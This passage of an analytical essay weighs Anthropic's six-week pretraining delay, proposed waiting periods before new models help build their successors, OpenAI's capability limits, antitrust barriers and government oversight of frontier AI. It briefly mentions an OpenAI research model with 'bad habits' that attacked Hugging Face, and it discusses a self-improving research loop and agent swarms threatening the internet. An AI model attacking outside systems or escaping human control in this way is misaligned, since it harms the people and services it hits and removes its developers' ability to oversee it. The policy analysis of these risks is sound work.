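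Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other measures. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun training and running its most sensitive models on a separate computing cluster that few people can access. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The staff transfers may matter more than the delay, since the transferred staff will not automatically return to their old teams in January.

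Anthropic also began a trial in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. His other four principles are risk assessments before training, internal use and release; compulsory tests by a government body or a licensed third party; embedded evaluators; and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Authorities could block the training or use of a model that failed. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

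Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las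 personas*. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused twice.

The proposals differ most on who decides. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Without these details, the plan has the same weakness as the two firms' promise to keep oversight.

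### What six weeks are worth

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few" means three, six weeks is a little under half the gap between US companies. It is more than two-thirds of a two-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

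The software gap looks smaller. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it has since GPT-2, a rival that keeps working gains about 11% in efficiency in six weeks. If progress is now twice as fast, the gain is about 24%. A customer might notice either, but neither is close to the decisive lead in Armstrong's model.

These figures assume that a six-week delay sets progress back by six weeks, which is probably an overestimate. Anthropic's small-scale research continues, so the run that starts in January can use ideas that did not exist in November. The company can also spend the time improving models it has already pretrained. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had been doing this all along, and whether the "pause" was just a normal gap between two stages of work.

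Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus of 26 October, saying it had put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The critic takes this as a sign that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter expected an employee to expose the company if the delay were fake. Both are reasons to believe that there was a delay, but neither shows how much progress Anthropic gave up.

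Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they saw the training schedule. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and then OpenAI for agreeing to admit them, but thinks the companies have partly retreated from the promise of employee-like access because they also want to protect their trade secrets. A rival deciding whether to slow down has little evidence beyond the company's own account.

### What a waiting period would do

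The research time lost to a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work. Suppose researchers work *f* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and use the old one while they wait. In a wait of *T* days they do work that would have taken *T*/*f* days with the new model, so they lose *T*(1 − 1/*f*) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
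|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled in a year. The company trained several new models in that time, so one new model probably adds much less than a doubling. In that case, the 14-day trial sets Anthropic back by only a few days per model. The setback grows as AI becomes better at AI research, so the wait slows progress slightly now but would slow it much more if the feedback loop takes off. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

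A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would also allow at most four to six generations of models a year to help build their successors, but it would not limit how much better each generation is. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and by the time the loop became dangerous, that model would itself work very fast. The wait would mainly give people time to study a new model before it shapes its successor. That time might have helped OpenAI notice the bad habits of the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

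Enforcement would be difficult. Under Amodei's proposal, the legal wait applies to frontier models whose capabilities have improved substantially, so a company could avoid triggering it by releasing a series of small improvements to its own researchers. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next one. Tech Trenches objects that in Anthropic's trial the company itself decides which research counts as safety research.

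### What restraint cost

Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would help maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason for caution, since a company that frightens its customers or regulators may lose more than one that is a few weeks late. Because a reputation for caution is useful, both companies also have a reason to overstate what they are giving up.

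Amodei has given the most specific estimate of a loss. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. The four-month delay did not stop the company from holding a record stock-market listing five months later. The estimate comes from the person who made the decision, and no one can know how the lead would have developed without the delay.

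In September, between its two pauses, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI kept its customers. A company that is turning customers away does not immediately lose sales by training less, and it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve its existing customers. A firm with spare capacity and customers inclined to leave would lose much more money from the same pause.

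Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a site that republishes other outlets' work, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. It reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic has much to lose in the coding market. But Neon was probably in training well before Anthropic decided to wait, so its release is evidence that Google did not slow its launches after the September appeals, rather than that it exploited Anthropic's pause. The reports on Neon and the delay also give no figures for how many customers switched.

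Anthropic was releasing products too. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It postponed a model that it could not have sold for some time. Any loss of customers from the six-week postponement would appear in 2027, when the next Claude arrives later than it might have.

### The listing of 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. On the day of Amodei's second essay they rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Investors apparently did not think that a six-week delay would ruin the company.

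The rise is nevertheless poor evidence that investors approved of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which obliged index funds to buy it. The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and according to Mynavi News, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after investors noticed. The prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month five weeks earlier, so the share price should already have reflected it. At most, we can conclude that a known delay of this size did not stop investors from putting $81 billion into the company.

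Tech Trenches sees a motive in the timing, because the company presented the delay as a risk factor in a legal document before its listing and as a sign of leadership afterwards. The accusation is plausible, but a sincere company with good lawyers would also disclose the delay before selling shares and publish an essay about it afterwards.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

The second step in Amodei's September plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether the companies had a good reason. A joint promise to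 train fewer models, or to release them later, could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to careless work and endanger the public. This resembles the arms-race argument's claim about oversight. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

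Companies have more freedom to agree on technical standards for safety, because courts normally weigh the effects of such standards on competition. Each company may also decide on its own to slow down, and rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all. Amodei's proposal of 30 November therefore avoids most of the difficulty with competition law, but an agreement among laboratories on how capable their products may become would probably need an exemption or explicit government backing. This supports the premise that firms cannot easily agree to stop, although the obstacle is a rule that a government could change.

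### What governments can already do

In September the White House introduced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary substitute for a law. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that breaks it could damage its reputation but would not be fined.

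US states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. This makes carelessness easier to see but does not let officials stop a training run. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with this law and keeps its own policy alongside it. He worries that companies could produce one document for the authorities and follow another. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the rules.

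The European Union's AI Act is stricter about products. It lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and, in serious cases, require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. But the Act is aimed mainly at models that companies place on that market, so it largely doesn't cover new systems that a developer uses only for its own research. A self-improving loop would run on such internal systems.

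A government can also act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to bar foreigners, including non-citizens inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of Anthropic's models. The company said this forced it to disable both models for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) calls it the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The episode is strong evidence that governments are not powerless over AI companies. But the government stopped the use of finished models, and the process Amodei fears takes place before release.

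A federal law on training lacked the support it needed in 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled and that President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and want to act, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might begin to threaten the internet some time between March and September 2027. A law could pass in time only if Congress moved unusually fast and Trump changed his mind.

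### The argument about China

Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If only US companies had to wait 60 to 90 days, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. If each new model speeds up research by a tenth, a wait would set US companies back 5 to 8 days per model, according to the table above, so a six-month lead would last for more than 20 generations. If each model doubled the speed of research, a wait would set them back 30 to 45 days, and the lead would disappear after four to six generations, or about a year. These estimates assume that Chinese developers face no wait and otherwise progress just as fast.

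The objection is therefore weak against the waiting period today, but much stronger in the situation for which Amodei designed it. He answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways, mainly through export controls, and that its lead leaves time for reasonable precautions. He also wants international coordination, and welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House and China agreed on in September. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei says. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Chinese companies were falling behind because US companies had made distillation (training one model on another's output) harder. Neither gives figures, and Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months comes from a company that benefits from tighter controls on its foreign competitors.

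### Too convenient or too small

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that rules for frontier laboratories would let the biggest companies write the law and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could stop it. Amodei had anticipated the first concern in September, noting that his support for regulation brought accusations of "regulatory capture".

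The charge fits some of his principles better than others. Audits, secure computer clusters and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they are a heavier burden on a newcomer about to reach the frontier. A waiting period, by contrast, sets back the most whichever company's new models speed up research the most, which is likely to be the leader. A law that contained only the waiting period would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its position.

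Others think the measures are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Critics could also cite Amodei himself, who wrote in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that time. Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed tests and audits would force a careless company to change anything.

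The same commenter who wrote about distillation defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's, it has reason to stay in the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its participation makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance by more than 7 percentage points, the world would be better off without it. The percentages are guesses, but they show how Amodei and his critics can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether Anthropic should be racing.

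The fear of being overtaken is also only a reason not to stop alone. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, in China as well as the United States. Amodei could not refuse such a pause for fear of being overtaken, so he would have to rely on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.
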